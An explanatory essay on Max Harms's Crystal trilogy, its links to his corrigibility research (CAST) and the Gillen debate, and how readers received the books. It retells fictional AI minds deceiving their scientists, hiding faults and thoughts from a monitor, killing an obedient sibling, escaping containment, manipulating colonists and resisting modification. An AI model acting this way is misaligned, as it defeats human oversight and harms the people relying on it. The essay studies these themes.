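Ivan Slovinsky, one of the senior scientists, has nicknamed the drive "three laws", after Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. At the gathering where Gallo gives her warning, Slovinsky orders Socrates to raise its arms to show how well the drive works. Socrates raises them, but Sacrifice is already dead, and the siblings comply only because none of them has a reason to refuse.

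A few days later, Naresh gives an order that Face has a reason to disobey. She has been asking about e-mail and about Gallo's page on a social network, and Naresh tells the robot to drop the subject. She starts reading about e-mail on the walk to the next appointment. Slovinsky's demonstration could not have revealed this disobedience, because the robot would have raised its arms whether it was obedient or merely indifferent to the order.

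Gallo knows that the drive is weaker than its nickname implies. She says that minds cannot run on laws, because almost everything carries some risk. A robot that must never harm anyone might switch itself off forever to avoid a one per cent chance that somebody stubs a toe. The team gave the goals numerical weights, with obedience and non-violence far above the rest. A heavier weight on obedience makes disobedience rarer, but a large enough gain towards another goal can still outweigh it.

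Even this is too optimistic, because Gallo imagines a single mind making the calculation, and the siblings can kill the one that obeys. The others had their own plans, and Sacrifice's constant resistance made her unbearable to them. In the history Wiki tells Face, they kill her in three successive generations.

### What the siblings learn from repairs

After the siblings first killed Sacrifice, Body refused commands. The scientists noticed, deleted every sibling and built the same set again, including Sacrifice. This time the others walled off their private thoughts, so Sacrifice did not see the attack coming, and afterwards they behaved as if she were still alive. But they had also created the first Safety, and he made Body avoid dangerous situations. Somebody noticed and ran a diagnostic, which showed that Sacrifice was missing. The scientists deleted everyone again.

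The third generation killed Sacrifice as soon as it could, and it also hides Safety. The scientists had deleted the siblings they caught deceiving them, but Body's memory archive survived, so Wiki knows the history and the next siblings have a record of how the deception was detected.

Something similar happens when the scientists replace Vista for getting absorbed in the grain of a piece of wood or the lines on a marble pillar. Her successor is less than a day old when the robot fails to recognise Marco, the young programmer, and he offers to fetch Yan to work on its perception. The new Vista spends strength to have Body say that Yan fixed the problem yesterday. The scientists wanted a Vista with better judgment about what to look at, but the new one also hides her faults from Yan, who could correct them.

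### The Advocate

The siblings believe that the scientists added the Advocate after the second round of deletions to keep the next Sacrifice alive. She is immensely strong and never weakens. When the siblings force one of their own to sleep, she presses them to wake the sleeper. But she cannot plan ahead, and she can reward or punish only actions that affect her Purpose at that moment. She fought for Sacrifice during the third killing but lost interest once Sacrifice was dead, because she cares only about the living.

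Myrodyn, Gallo's successor, learns that Sacrifice is gone and sets out to repair the damage in secret. He works with Naresh, reasoning team leader Martin Chase, and Chase's assistant, John Kolheim. Zephyr has prepared a secure laboratory on the edge of the city, and Myrodyn wants to quarantine the robot there until the new drive is ready. Naresh argues that a normal schedule would attract less attention. Face and Growth, who need the web for their own plans, side with him, and Myrodyn gives in.

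The scientists ask the siblings to help design a better Advocate. She gets her own cortex for predicting coups and an algorithm that searches the others' thoughts for murderous intent. Twelve days after Face woke, the scientists have to switch the siblings off completely to install her. Face says that "terrified" is probably the best human word for how she felt, since nothing would stop the scientists from leaving the siblings off. Even Safety thinks the shutdown is the best choice available.

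The new Advocate can read the others' private thoughts, yet within hours Face hardly notices her. She is looking for violence between siblings and has no interest in Body or the outside world, so Growth can keep secretly hiring programmers abroad while she watches. The scientists put her inside the robot but gave her no reason to care whether the others deceive people.

### Should the robot obey?

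Naresh wants the new drive to be obedience again. He accepts that obedience made the old drive offensive to the others, but he expects the new Advocate to protect this one. Myrodyn says obedience would condemn Socrates to eternal slavery. Naresh calls "slavery" a loaded word. He says Socrates will want to serve after the operation, and that giving it this wish is no different from giving it a taste for ice cream. Myrodyn cannot answer this properly because he has promised the siblings to keep secret that Socrates is several minds. Only the new sibling would want to serve, and the others would have to live with her.

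Myrodyn's other objection, which does not depend on the secret, is that nobody can be both fully moral and fully obedient, because sometimes the right thing is to defy a dictator, a majority or the law. Naresh replies that a robot ordered to rob a bank could still choose the method that hurts the fewest people. Myrodyn thinks this concedes the point, since the robot would then need moral judgment.

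Naresh has a better argument for making the robot obey. Hundreds of years ago people did not think slavery was wrong, and a machine built then might have gone on accepting it. People today may have moral blind spots too, but they can tell an obedient robot to stop once they discover their mistake.

Chase asks why a robot with its own moral sense could not learn better in the same way. The idea of a moral system that can rewrite itself alarms Naresh, but Myrodyn says the robot may not need to rewrite its own. It could want to match human values, whatever they turn out to be. Such a robot might not have led the abolitionists in the age of slavery, but as opinion changed, it would have seen that it ought to value everyone's freedom. It could then have asked a person it trusted to add that value. Myrodyn compares this to exercise, which he doesn't want to do but wants to want to do.

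His plan requires the robot to work out what people value, notice that its own goals fall short and pick the right person to ask. If it has misread human values, it may never see a reason to ask. An obedient robot would not have to notice anything, but everything would then depend on the people giving the orders.

### Heart

The scientists finish planning away from Body, and the sibling they build is closer to Myrodyn's idea than to Naresh's. They install Heart on the evening of Face's fourteenth day. Wiki suspects that she is Face's twin because both want to know about humans, but Face sees the difference. When Heart sees a person in a forest, she wonders why the person wants to be there, while Face wonders how to get the person's attention. Vista adds that Heart does not seek to obey.

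Heart soon dominates the group and does most of the talking to the scientists. She tells Myrodyn how she would help the bakers she put out of work, without asking the others for help with the answer. Face thinks Myrodyn smiles because he believes he has given a conscience to the most important being on the planet. But he has learned something only about Heart, and nothing about the siblings who kept quiet. One of them, Face, continues her research into hiring mercenaries that night.

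The others also take advantage of her honesty. When one of Naresh's staff notices odd web traffic, Heart has no idea what it means. Her siblings tell her that Wiki has been exploring obscure parts of the web, and this satisfies both her and Naresh.

With the new Advocate on watch, Heart survives, unlike Sacrifice. But the siblings had already gained full control of a computer outside the laboratory at ten past five on the day of her installation, a little over four hours before she woke. The scientists made Heart care about people, but this doesn't make her want to keep herself or her siblings confined. Twenty-three days after her creation, she tells the others that they must escape.

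### Why an agent might resist correction

The siblings lack corrigibility, which Harms now studies. Soon after he published *Red Heart*, Shapira hosted a discussion of corrigibility between Harms and Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*. Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that reliably works to keep a particular person or group, its "principal", in charge. Such an agent accepts correction and shutdown, follows orders, and keeps the principal informed. His closest human example is a good personal assistant who comes back from an errand to say that a decision has come up and the boss should make it.

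Obedience is only part of making the AI safe. In Wiki's account, Sacrifice uses her strength to fight her siblings but never to warn the scientists about them. An off switch is not enough either, because an AI that lets people shut it down might still manipulate them.

Harms also distinguishes a corrigible AI from one that people can correct only because it is weak. He puts GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, in the second group because it could not stop anyone from changing it. The siblings are in the same position when Body lies on the operating table with its chest open. Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A boss can manage an unwilling employee by threatening to fire him, but the threat becomes less effective as the employee gains power. The siblings gain power as they rent servers and hire people.

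In the first chapter, the robot tells Naresh why a mind might resist even a small change. The old Vista did not want to die, although she knew that Naresh would install a modified version of her in the morning. Her replacement would want slightly different things, so nobody would be left to pursue the old Vista's goal.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms's proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), is meant to remove this kind of reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. In *0. CAST*, his overview of the idea, Harms warns against training an AI to be corrigible as one of many desirable properties. As Wilbin of 80,000 Hours summarises the problem, the other goals give the AI reasons to resist being shut down.

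An AI built this way could still do useful work, such as looking for a cure for a disease, but only because its principal wanted a cure. If the principal told it to stop, it would have no wish of its own to continue.

MIRI lists the Crystal trilogy alongside Harms's research without connecting the two, and Shapira links corrigibility to *Red Heart*. Reading *Crystal Society* as a case for CAST is therefore an interpretation, but the plot fits it well. Obedience was Sacrifice's only Purpose, but the robot had four others, and the siblings who held them killed her. Heart, whose drive is benevolence, also has rivals who deceive her and conspire against her. A real AI with several goals need not contain separate minds that can kill one another, so Gallo's weighted sum, in which other goals can still outweigh obedience, is probably the more realistic version of the problem.

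By Harms's later standard, Naresh was closer to the right goal than Myrodyn, although he misunderstood the mind he had built. His point about slavery is a good argument for corrigibility, because people who may be wrong about morality should want a machine they can correct.

Myrodyn's objection still applies, because a corrigible AI would serve a dictator if the dictator were its principal. Even a harmless refusal counts against an AI on this view, and Harms cites GPT-5's refusal to give the lyrics of a Beatles song as an example of incorrigibility. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a plain-language restatement of his essays, treats corrigibility as a way to gain time while the risk from AI is acute, and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long run. A temporary arrangement is easier to accept, but a dictator could still do a lot of damage while it lasted.

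### Gillen's case against the proposal

Gillen agrees that corrigibility would be an excellent target, because it would let people survive a mistake, but he objects to CAST's method. He describes it as a cycle in which developers look for ways an AI is not corrigible, patch them and look again, and he thinks this works badly as engineering when examined in detail. If people understood AI much more deeply and built it very differently, he would favour aiming for corrigibility over trying to give it human values.

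The laboratory in *Crystal Society* shows one way that patching can go wrong, since each repair leaves the scientists with siblings who are better at hiding. Harms's reply, in principle, is that an AI that was already nearly corrigible would want its principal to find its remaining faults and would help look for them, whereas the siblings want to keep theirs. But this would work only if the first version were close enough to corrigible. Harms has since written about flaws in CAST, including its brittleness. For example, an AI that had learned a slightly wrong idea of what it means for people to have power might be hard to train out of it, and might sincerely believe that it was keeping them in charge.

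In the debate, Harms agrees that persuading Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to aim for corrigibility would not be enough to change the outcome. He opposes building superintelligence at all, and says an attempt to build a corrigible one would fail. He puts the chance of doom above 80 per cent if companies carry on as they are. He defends CAST as the least bad target for companies that refuse to stop, and says it might leave them with ten problems to solve instead of eleven, though Gillen doubts it helps even that much.

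Experiments could help to settle this, but Wiblin reports that when 80,000 Hours interviewed Harms on 19 October 2025, nobody had produced a benchmark, a training run or a paper testing CAST in practice, and Harms was looking for collaborators. One useful experiment would train one model only to be corrigible and another to be corrigible and pursue other goals as well. It would then compare how they respond to corrections that would make them lose something, rather than to trivial requests such as raising their arms.

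## What becomes of the minds after they leave the laboratory?

The siblings stay at peace while they have to share one robot, but go to war once they have other computers to move into and machines to fight with. By the end of the trilogy, Earth is molten, one sibling has burrowed into Mars, and Face survives only in copies of the woman who loved her.

### From Rome to an alien ship

The siblings pay for their escape with money they earned online. Body later tells Avram Malka, a cyborg mercenary, that it broke through the university's security and hired a lawyer in Moscow, some actors and Malka himself to get it out of Rome. Captain Zephyr and a few other American soldiers steal the robot and desert. Zephyr has secretly belonged for years to Las Águilas Rojas (the Red Eagles), a militant movement that rejects automation and wants an equal society.

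Crystal, as the robot now calls itself, has found an odd refuge for a robot. Zephyr is lonely and feels that the movement and its leader, Phoenix, have betrayed her, but she cannot manage without their help. Crystal becomes her lover and the one person she trusts.

The first novel ends in orbit. Robert Stephano, who owns the Olympus space station, has brought the robot there to settle its quarrel with the alien Nameless. Slovinsky, one of the scientists from Rome, smuggles ten kilograms of explosive onto the alien ship, hands it to one of the Nameless and suggests taking it close to the engines. The alien instead carries it to another level, away from its own garden. The explosive fails to go off when the timer reaches zero, and Wiki cannot find a defect. The siblings then tell the Nameless that they have invisible bombs and will destroy the ship if it leaves without permission. The Nameless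 have never met a liar, so they believe the threat and take the robot and six humans to Mars.

At this stage the siblings can still work together even though they want different things. Heart and Face both want Malka to come. Heart thinks he might recover from his addiction and apathy, while Face expects the colonists to shun him, which would make him cling to anyone who was kind. Body tries to tempt him by saying that a woman he misses will be there, but Malka stays behind.

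Heart loses a larger dispute. She wants to tell Stephano what the siblings have learned about the Nameless so that he can prevent a war, but Face blocks her with the support of Growth and Safety. A war would suit Face because people might then see the robot's actions as self-defence. In the book's last lines, Face pictures herself as emperor of Mars and imagines that in a billion years Wiki will date a new age from her arrival.

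### Plants, a dog and a blind spot

In *Mentalidad*, the Spanish edition of *Crystal Mentality*, Harms (2021) reveals that the Nameless are plants, black vines with broad leaves that fill walled gardens on the ship. The large animals that people had taken for the aliens only run errands for them. The plants, or stalks, use computers that look like stones to steer robots and talk by radio. They have no inborn capacity for language, and Body says a greeting takes them the kind of effort a person would need to factor a quadratic. This helps explain the garbled abuse they sent to Earth. The passengers have been hurting their hosts by stepping on the leaves.

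One passage in the first novel gives the stalks' view. For them, a thought is a hollow that opens and then fills or collapses. When they cannot work out why the visitors have come, the hollow for knowledge fills with ignorance. They call the visitors demons and the robot a sorcerer of madness, though they consider it more of a person than any other demon. They give the name God to whatever moves their ship. Face later says that the alien computers hold only a basic program for flying ships, so the stalks' God may be an autopilot.

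A Goodreads reader called Anna found the aliens rather one-dimensional, but they contrast well with the siblings, who talk constantly and lie routinely. Harms told 80,000 Hours that the trilogy explores minds more broadly, and he mentioned the aliens and a chapter told by a dog. Dogs lack language, like the stalks, but unlike the stalks they can live happily among people. Major, a dog who survives to the last chapter, has no plans for humanity. He follows a nine-year-old girl named Xandra and barks in support when she defies the AI in charge of her.

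Face finds it strange that the alien Nameless are so gullible. She reflects that every mind has blind spots and wonders what hers are. She discovers one on Mars, where she is so busy watching her siblings that she forgets about the Nameless, whom she has threatened and robbed.

### Winning over Mars

The colonists of Rodríguez Station belong to Las Águilas, and their leader, Pedro Velasco, says AI is illegal there. Body soon discovers that simple AIs already run the reactor and the mining robots. Velasco keeps the android under guard, so it makes friends with a girl called Sheyla, who takes it to a workshop one night. While she sleeps, it makes her a glowing metal flower. It also builds two robot arms and a small scout, and asks her not to tell anyone.

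A few weeks later the robot is secretly repairing and automating the station. It uses speakers hidden along a corridor to tell Arya, a colonist who wants it gone, that it is having sex with Velasco at that moment and has been making him cocaine. Sheyla then gives Arya a telescope fitted to a spacesuit helmet as a present, which reminds her of watching the stars with her father in California.

Arya has the facts she needs but reaches the wrong conclusion. She reasons that people build machines to serve, so Velasco must have corrupted an obedient one, and she decides that the colony should accept Crystal's help. Harms later told 80,000 Hours that no one has ever been able to have a personal relationship with a billion people, but that a chatbot with one memory across all its users might. Crystal does this on the scale of a small town. It has read everyone's file, and it uses a child's friendship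 to reach a woman who had seen through its arguments.

Arya has barely made up her mind when the Nameless bomb the station. Safety has been watching for an attack and saves the robot by disconnecting it from the station's main computer. By the time the siblings can send a warning, the colonists have 16 seconds. Arya's roommate dies beside her. The siblings wake about twenty hours later, and Face realises she should have expected the attack. She thinks the robot had been safe for so long only because the aliens struggle to coordinate.

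### The arithmetic of a head start

Before the bombs fall, Face spends days thinking about her siblings. She leaves the colonists to Heart and Dream and splits herself into imaginary Greeks, including a king, a scholar and a soldier, who argue with one another. They conclude that Growth will probably end up ruling the universe.

Her reasoning starts with Adam and Eve. Suppose they have two daughters, each daughter has two more, and so on, with as many men as women and the older generations dying off. Generation *n* then has 2ⁿ people, which gives 32,768 in the fifteenth. Now suppose that women in each generation have one more daughter than their mothers did. Generation *n* then has 2 × *n*! people, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n*. That gives 240 people in the fifth generation and about 2.6 trillion in the fifteenth. (Face's own figure is slightly lower.)

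The first pattern is like a business that spends its profits on opening more shops, while in the second the business also pays for research into better ways of making money. Face thinks an AI that can rewrite its own code will follow the second pattern, because each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next.

The difference matters most for a rival who starts late. Under plain doubling, a family with a one-generation head start is always twice as large as its rival. With growing families, the leader is *n* times as large when it reaches generation *n*, so it is fifteen times as large in the fifteenth generation. Growth has wanted to become better at growing since he was created, while the others had to work out that they needed to.

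Face asks what might slow him down. She reasons that people on an island run out of land, but clever people build boats, and she assumes that a smarter mind will get past any barrier she can think of. This is the weakest step in her argument, because digging ore and building factories take time even for an intelligent mind, and the siblings still have to do both on Mars.

### Why promises stop working

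Weaker siblings could combine against Growth, and Face sees that Dream and Vista have done so. She considers her own alliance with Wiki, Safety and Heart, but Safety would probably accept if Growth offered to spare his life in return for betraying the others at the right moment.

Perhaps Safety could rewrite himself so that betrayal became impossible. In game theory, giving up an option can be an advantage. Face imagines two charioteers racing towards each other. If one puts on a blindfold, the other has to swerve, because the blindfolded driver can no longer choose to.

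She spends days considering how this would work in a mind like theirs, which scores every possible future and acts to bring about those with higher scores. Gallo's objection to rules, that almost every action carries some risk, also applies to the obvious method of making betrayal infinitely bad. Safety would then care only about avoiding betrayal, and might kill himself to be sure of avoiding it.

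A large enough reward could outweigh a finite penalty for betrayal, just as it could outweigh the value the scientists placed on obedience. Safety's idea of what counts as betrayal might also change as he learned more, or he could hide a small process that later restored his old goal. A penalty heavy enough to prevent betrayal would burden him forever. After the war, he might fly off into deep space simply to avoid betraying an ally by accident. Safety would probably regard that future self as somebody else and refuse the change.

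Face has just learned how easily the meaning of a goal can shift. She had thought of herself as part of Crystal, whom many people loved. Then she came to see Crystal as a fiction, which meant that almost nobody knew her. Her goal had not changed, but most of what she had achieved no longer counted towards it. A reader called Tony wrote on Goodreads in 2017 that this crisis, told from her point of view, was part of what made the second book outstanding.

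Before Mars, the siblings kept their agreements because each expected to go on needing the others' cooperation to get time with Body. A fight for the universe, however, eventually ends. No sibling has a reason to keep its promises in the last battle, so none can be trusted to keep them in the battle before, and the same reasoning runs back to the present. Self-improvement gives the siblings something worth a final fight, and it also means that the mind that made a promise may not be the one that has to keep it.

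Dream and Vista escape this problem by merging. Face finds that both changed their own code a couple of days before they joined forces. By the final war they are a single mind, Vision, with a Dream part and a Vista part. Vision has twice the processing power of any other sibling and nearly twice the strength.

### Mask, who wanted to stay dead

Face cannot edit her own code without alerting the others, so she looks for a mind she can edit. The siblings once made an exact copy of her, called Mask, and Growth insisted on giving the copy a wish to die. Mask used Body to delete herself. But hidden logs recorded everything Body did, including the deletion, so they contained a complete description of Mask.

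Face rebuilds Mask's code but does not dare run it, because Mask would stay alive long enough to make sure nobody could ever bring her back. Face thinks Mask might even gather power and try to alter her siblings for that purpose. This is one of the cleverest touches in the trilogy, since it applies the usual argument about survival and power to a mind whose goal is to be dead.

Face studies the code and plans to replace Mask's goal with her own. By the time of the war, she consists of many smaller minds, including one for war and one for robotics. Her old self remains only as a shell for the Advocate to inspect. She has also found a way to plan murder even though the Advocate can read her thoughts. She imagines a soldier who wants to kill her siblings, and she merely disapproves of him. The Advocate takes the soldier for someone other than Face.

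### The battle for the crystal

The siblings build a base from part of an alien ship that has crashed on Mars. The wreck contains more crystals like their own. Everyone except Wiki understands that whoever moves into one will be free of the others, and for hours they quietly block one another. Then Wiki sends drones to examine a crystal that Safety has told his robots to guard. When one of the robots hits a drone, Wiki assumes it is a programming mistake and offers to correct it, but the others have already begun to act.

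Face's secret weapon is Zephyr, whose new legs Face built. Zephyr had complained that Face was altering her nerves without asking and treating her like a doll. Face answered that Zephyr had agreed to it before she passed out, and offered to play her the recording. The other siblings can hear everything Crystal says, so Face marks certain words with jolts of pain and warmth in the legs, and Zephyr works out that there is a hidden message. When the fighting starts, Face uses the legs to tell Zephyr that she must cut Crystal's cables, falsely claiming that an alien program has seized Crystal.

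The siblings also use the Advocate, whom the scientists installed to stop them killing one another, as a weapon. Vision tells Wiki that she means to kill him and turn the universe into chaos. Wiki has never learned to hide his thoughts, and he reacts so violently that the Advocate puts him to sleep indefinitely. Vision hides her own intentions, so the Advocate does nothing to her. Later Face and Growth get rid of Safety in much the same way, by pointing out the violence in his mind.

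Face blows up the chemical plant, then promises Vision that she will betray Growth while assuring Growth that she is tricking Vision. She also messages one of the few humans at the base that she has killed everyone and that he is next, because frightened people make a useful distraction. Growth kills him and three others. Zephyr, in a torn spacesuit, fights her way through hundreds of robots, reaches the crystal and pulls out the cables.

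The three minds still awake inside it are now cut off, and two of them are pleased. Growth says he has won, because he left a copy of himself, called Acorn, on Earth, and it may already control the planet. Vision cannot stop laughing. She has just launched a copy of herself into space in one of the alien crystals, and she expects the copy to have the base bombed, which would kill her too.

They can be cheerful about dying because an exact copy will pursue the same goal. In the laboratory, the old Vista had dreaded her replacement because it would want slightly different things. Face is in a harder position than Growth or Vision because she wants people to know *her*. She had worried that an altered version of herself would not bother to keep the old Face in people's minds.

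Heart has no part in this battle. By then she is no longer among the minds in the crystal, though a descendant of hers is very important in the third book.

### The last book

*Eternidad* (Harms, 2021) begins with Face awake and alone in the crystal, because the instructions that Zephyr passed to the technicians at the Indian station left Growth, Vision, Wiki and Safety dormant. Face confesses to the station's director that Socrates was never one mind, and describes herself as the part that seeks love and wants humanity to flourish. She confesses to distract him while she takes over the station's computers, but she also enjoys it, because for once people are paying attention to Face and not to Crystal. Within one chapter she calls Zephyr both her servant and perhaps her only friend.

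Face hopes to find a weapon in the sleeping minds, since she has the memories of the two whose copies she must fight. Acorn proves the more dangerous. By the final chapters, Earth is dark and smoking, and the Moon is in pieces. Face lures Acorn's ships to the Sun, which flares to as much as a hundred times its normal brightness. The flare kills Face, destroys the ships, strips away Earth's atmosphere and boils what is left of the oceans. Vision survives by digging deep into Mars, but even she cannot work out what physics could have caused the flare.

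The next chapter is named after Face, but its narrator is a simulation of Zephyr. Face began the first novel by saying that she remembers her own birth perfectly, whereas this narrator's earliest memory is of hiding from her mother in a wardrobe, and she cannot remember being born. Vision is running many copies of Zephyr inside Mars to find out what Face did to the Sun. The copies communicate secretly by noticing which memories load a few nanoseconds faster, because the others have been thinking about those. Together they gain the use of a laser on one of Vision's ships.

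They aim it at the Nexus, a refuge for human survivors. The AI in charge there is Athena, Heart's descendant, whom Myrodyn built. She wants people to run, breathe and sing as they always have, so she hides the truth from them. When Xandra, the girl with the dog, rebels, Athena offers her a sedative and a video game, then suggests erasing her memories so she can have a normal childhood.

Athena sends back a recording in which another Zephyr, who now has black wings and silver eyes, visits the Nexus and talks Xandra into leaving. Athena says Face has changed this Zephyr and that she is ceasing to be human. Zephyr answers that being human means finding out what it is to be human. Before taking Xandra, she promises to leave everyone else in peace.

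The narrator decides that Athena must have faked the promise. She takes the recording as proof that Athena's ethics forbid stopping anyone who chooses the truth, and she plans to use this to reach the rest. The epilogue is her appeal to the people in the Nexus, and it explains the prologue's puzzle. The prison is the refuge, Athena is the God who runs it, and the whole trilogy is a message to the people inside.

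### Do the goals survive?

Face's goal survives her death largely intact. In the first chapter of the trilogy, she wants every human to adore her. In the last chapter, the narrator is a human mind that has a childhood in Wisconsin and has absorbed Face. She looks forward to the day when everyone in the universe will know her name and shout their love for her.

It has also become harder to judge. Zephyr's copies feel real grief for the people who died, and they want the survivors to be free as well as adoring. Face may have learned from Zephyr what it is like to care about someone, or she may have found a more persuasive way to make the same demand. Dismissing the promise as a forgery is very convenient for her, and the reader has only her word that it is one.

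Vision says that little of Dream remains in her, yet she sounds like Dream when she welcomes the coming fight with Acorn as a puzzle worthy of her genius. Vista wanted to perceive everything, and Vision calls herself the god of perception. Before Athena threw her out of the Nexus, Vision had sent trillions of tiny machines into the brains of everyone there and copied their memories. Heart's concern for people also survives in Athena, in a rigid form. The minds in these books change their bodies, names and memories more easily than they change what they want, although a merger or a redesign can change how they pursue it.

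### One AI or many?

In his 80,000 Hours interview, published in February 2026, Harms said that closely matched laboratories may produce many competing AIs, though he still thinks a single dominant AI is a plausible risk. The trilogy doesn't settle which is more likely. Growth, the favourite to win, is defeated by a trick with a star, and at the end Vision, Athena and the Zephyrs all hold some power. But having several AIs does not save Earth. The narrator counts Zephyr, Xandra and eighty-five other humans as alive, and two powers are competing for their loyalty.

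For real laboratories, much depends on which of Face's two families AI progress resembles. If progress is like plain doubling, companies that are level today could stay roughly level for years. If each advance also speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could become decisive. The novels assume the second pattern, which makes their war faster, but they are not evidence that real progress follows it. Harms does not base his case for the danger on rapid self-improvement. In the same interview he said that it "has never been a load-bearing part of the MIRI story", and that it might take hours or years.

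The siblings also fight in milliseconds, with no courts, customers or governments to restrain them. AIs that belong to rival companies would at first depend on all of these, and on people to run the power stations. That dependence might keep the AIs dealing with one another for a long time, as the siblings did when they cooperated, but only while they still needed what people provide.

Harms tests a story by changing a detail and seeing whether the danger goes away. Vision could not have escaped as she did without the alien crystals on Mars. But Growth had put Acorn on Earth before the flight to Mars, presumably on ordinary human computers. So one of the siblings had already left the arrangement that kept them honest while the others were still bargaining over who would move the robot's hands.

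## How did readers receive the novels, and did the books change their views on AI risk?

Most people who rated the Crystal novels on Goodreads liked them, but not many had rated them by March 2026, about ten years after the first book came out.

| Rating | *Crystal Society* | *Crystal Mentality* |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 323 | 124 |
| Four stars | 316 | 126 |
| Three stars | 129 | 42 |
| Two stars | 33 | 8 |
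| One star | 14 | 0 |
| All ratings | 815 | 300 |
| Average | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The sequel's slightly higher average rating is weak evidence that it is the better book, because people who disliked the first one had little reason to read it. ConciseAlan wrote in 2018 that he would probably not read the rest of the series. Daniel Grey began *Crystal Society* excited that two more books were coming, but by the end was content not to find out what happens to the characters.

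Readers who continued past the first book disagreed about the sequels. Tony thought the second, *Crystal Mentality*, was vastly better than the first. Hadas Sloin, who had given the first book five stars, liked the second much less because the robot had become less human and so less compelling. Another Goodreads reviewer, Timothy, had enjoyed being in on the siblings' schemes, as in a heist film, and complained that the sequel reports them after the fact. The third book seems to have been less well received. In September 2020 a reader was tempted to try it "despite the subpar reviews". Sebastian, who had finished all three by 2018, thought the sequels merely continued the story in the world the first book had built.

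Even the first book's raters are a self-selected group. Harms barely advertised it, so many of them probably heard of it from people who already liked this kind of fiction. In the five-star *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*, shurain called it "heavily influenced by the LessWrong community". Bria listed references to "the favorite memes of my in-group" among the ways to win her love as a reader. Eric Herboso, who also loved the book, wished Harms had cut the references that don't advance the plot.

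A friendly audience does not always give high ratings, though. One Goodreads user's list includes *Crystal Society* alongside stories by Yudkowsky and by Scott Alexander, a blogger with many of the same readers. *Crystal Society* then averaged 4.10 from 807 ratings, while Yudkowsky's *Dark Lord's Answer* averaged 3.73 from 398. These readers seem to consider *Crystal Society* one of the better books of its kind, but it is unclear how readers outside this audience would receive it.

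### The laboratory and everything after it

Readers most often say that the book is original while the robot is in the laboratory and fairly ordinary afterwards. In the review at the top of the Goodreads page, from January 2016, a reader whom another reviewer calls Kaj gave the first half five out of five and the second half three. Kaj was sorry that the story turned from the politics inside the robot's mind to the plans of the AI as a whole. After that, Kaj wrote, the plot is not so different from "a million other sci-fi works", though the aliens are a highlight.

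Other readers were harsher about the later parts of the book. Grey gave the first half 4.5 stars and read it in a day, but gave the second half 2 stars and took nearly a month to read it. Eva forced herself through everything after the opening part. On the review site StoryGraph, robotowilliam was bored by the second half in 2018 and gave the book two out of five, then raised the rating to three after rereading it in 2021. By then robotowilliam enjoyed the siblings but still had no patience with Zephyr, the Águilas or the clipped English that many characters speak, and wanted far more of the society outsmarting clever people.

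Readers disagreed about which parts of the book were best. Christopher Galias thought the middle half was the strongest. Another reader thought the AI material was brilliant and liked the last arc, but cringed at the human scenes in the middle. Senzanom, writing in April 2016, criticised the opening for using the narrator's ignorance of the world as an excuse to spend about a hundred pages explaining everything. Grace found the later part different but not disappointing. David Thomas considered buying a Kindle just to read the sequels, and called the Nameless his favourite aliens in all fiction.

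The laboratory chapters stand out because the siblings share one body and people who could delete them are watching it. Almost any remark to a scientist is therefore also a move against a brother or sister. Once the robot has money, allies and a ship, Harms has to create tension in other ways, often through chases and bombs.

In February 2017 Zachary Jacobi advised people to read the first half "as a tract about how AI might be difficult to contain" and to treat the second half as optional. The advice is sensible for anyone who wants only the containment story, but it skips Face's attempts to work out whether a rival could bind himself to a promise, and Mask, the copy who wants to stay dead. Both are as inventive as anything in the laboratory.

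### Length, prose, people and sex

The harshest complaint about length comes from Chris, who in April 2024 called the novel "as disrespectful of your time as they come". Chris objected to the scores of pages on how the siblings get round a firewall, where most authors would just say they hacked it, and added that the technical details are inconsistent. Chris thought a decent editor could have turned the novel into a good 250-page book.

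Replacing the explanation with a bare statement that the robot hacked the firewall would leave readers with nothing to check. They can dispute whether the escape is believable only because Harms shows how it works. His explanations are harder to defend when they repeat earlier ones. A reader of *Crystal Mentality* complained in November 2025 that it keeps repeating ideas the first book had established.

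Reviewers who admire the ideas often excuse weaknesses in the writing. Maja, who read the first two novels aloud with a friend and thought them ideal for arguing over, found the prose functional and many of the humans one-dimensional. Eva was repeatedly distracted by "it's" where Harms meant "its". A February 2017 review on Goodreads ranked Harms first among the few science fiction writers who know the modern philosophy of AI, but wanted livelier human characters. Herboso, however, thought every character felt distinct and alive.

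Readers also disagree about the sex. Grey said a robot's affair with a woman was one of the things that made the second half read like strange fan fiction of itself. Bria listed "hot robot sex" among the book's attractions, and a June 2021 reviewer called it the best android sex scene they had read, but said it was also the only one.

Maja instead objected that the book kept presenting sweeping claims about human sexuality as plain truth, such as that all friendships tend to become sexual. She thought these claims were false. They come from Face, who learned about human bodies largely from pornography, so Harms may have meant her to be wrong. If he did, Maja did not notice, though she was an attentive reader. Harms's own 2025 essay on fiction singles out psychology as a subject where authors pass on mistakes without anyone noticing.

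### How the book got around

A LessWrong user who was halfway through the novel recommended it in a separate post, which was downvoted for reasons that had little to do with the book. One downvoter objected to the poster's other writing, and other users pointed out that the site had a regular thread for media recommendations and that someone had mentioned the novel two days earlier.

The book did better in audio. Eneasz Brodski's *The Methods of Rationality Podcast* (2011) began with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and has more than 500 episodes. It bills itself as the internet's first source of rationalist fiction in audio, and its website gives *Crystal Society* its own section beside that story. The reader called Max preferred the recording to the text.

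Harms also appeared on The Bayesian Conspiracy, a podcast from the same circle, in 2017 and again in October 2025. He had helped the hosts start a LessWrong group in Denver about a decade earlier.

The trilogy is little known outside this circle. In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Lunt counts it among his favourite series and treats its obscurity as evidence against the theory that good work always finds its audience. That evidence is weaker if few people would have enjoyed the books anyway. Lunt allows that hidden gems mostly exist for people with unusual tastes, and a 559-page novel about bargaining between parts of a robot may have reached a fair share of the people who would enjoy it.

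A biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks describes Harms as a MIRI researcher and says the series has won wide acclaim from "leading voices in AI development". The biography is promotional and doesn't name any of them.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

In his 2025 essay, Harms writes that multiple people working in AI safety have credited *Crystal Society* with waking them up to the risks of AI and changing their lives. He does not name them or say how many there are.

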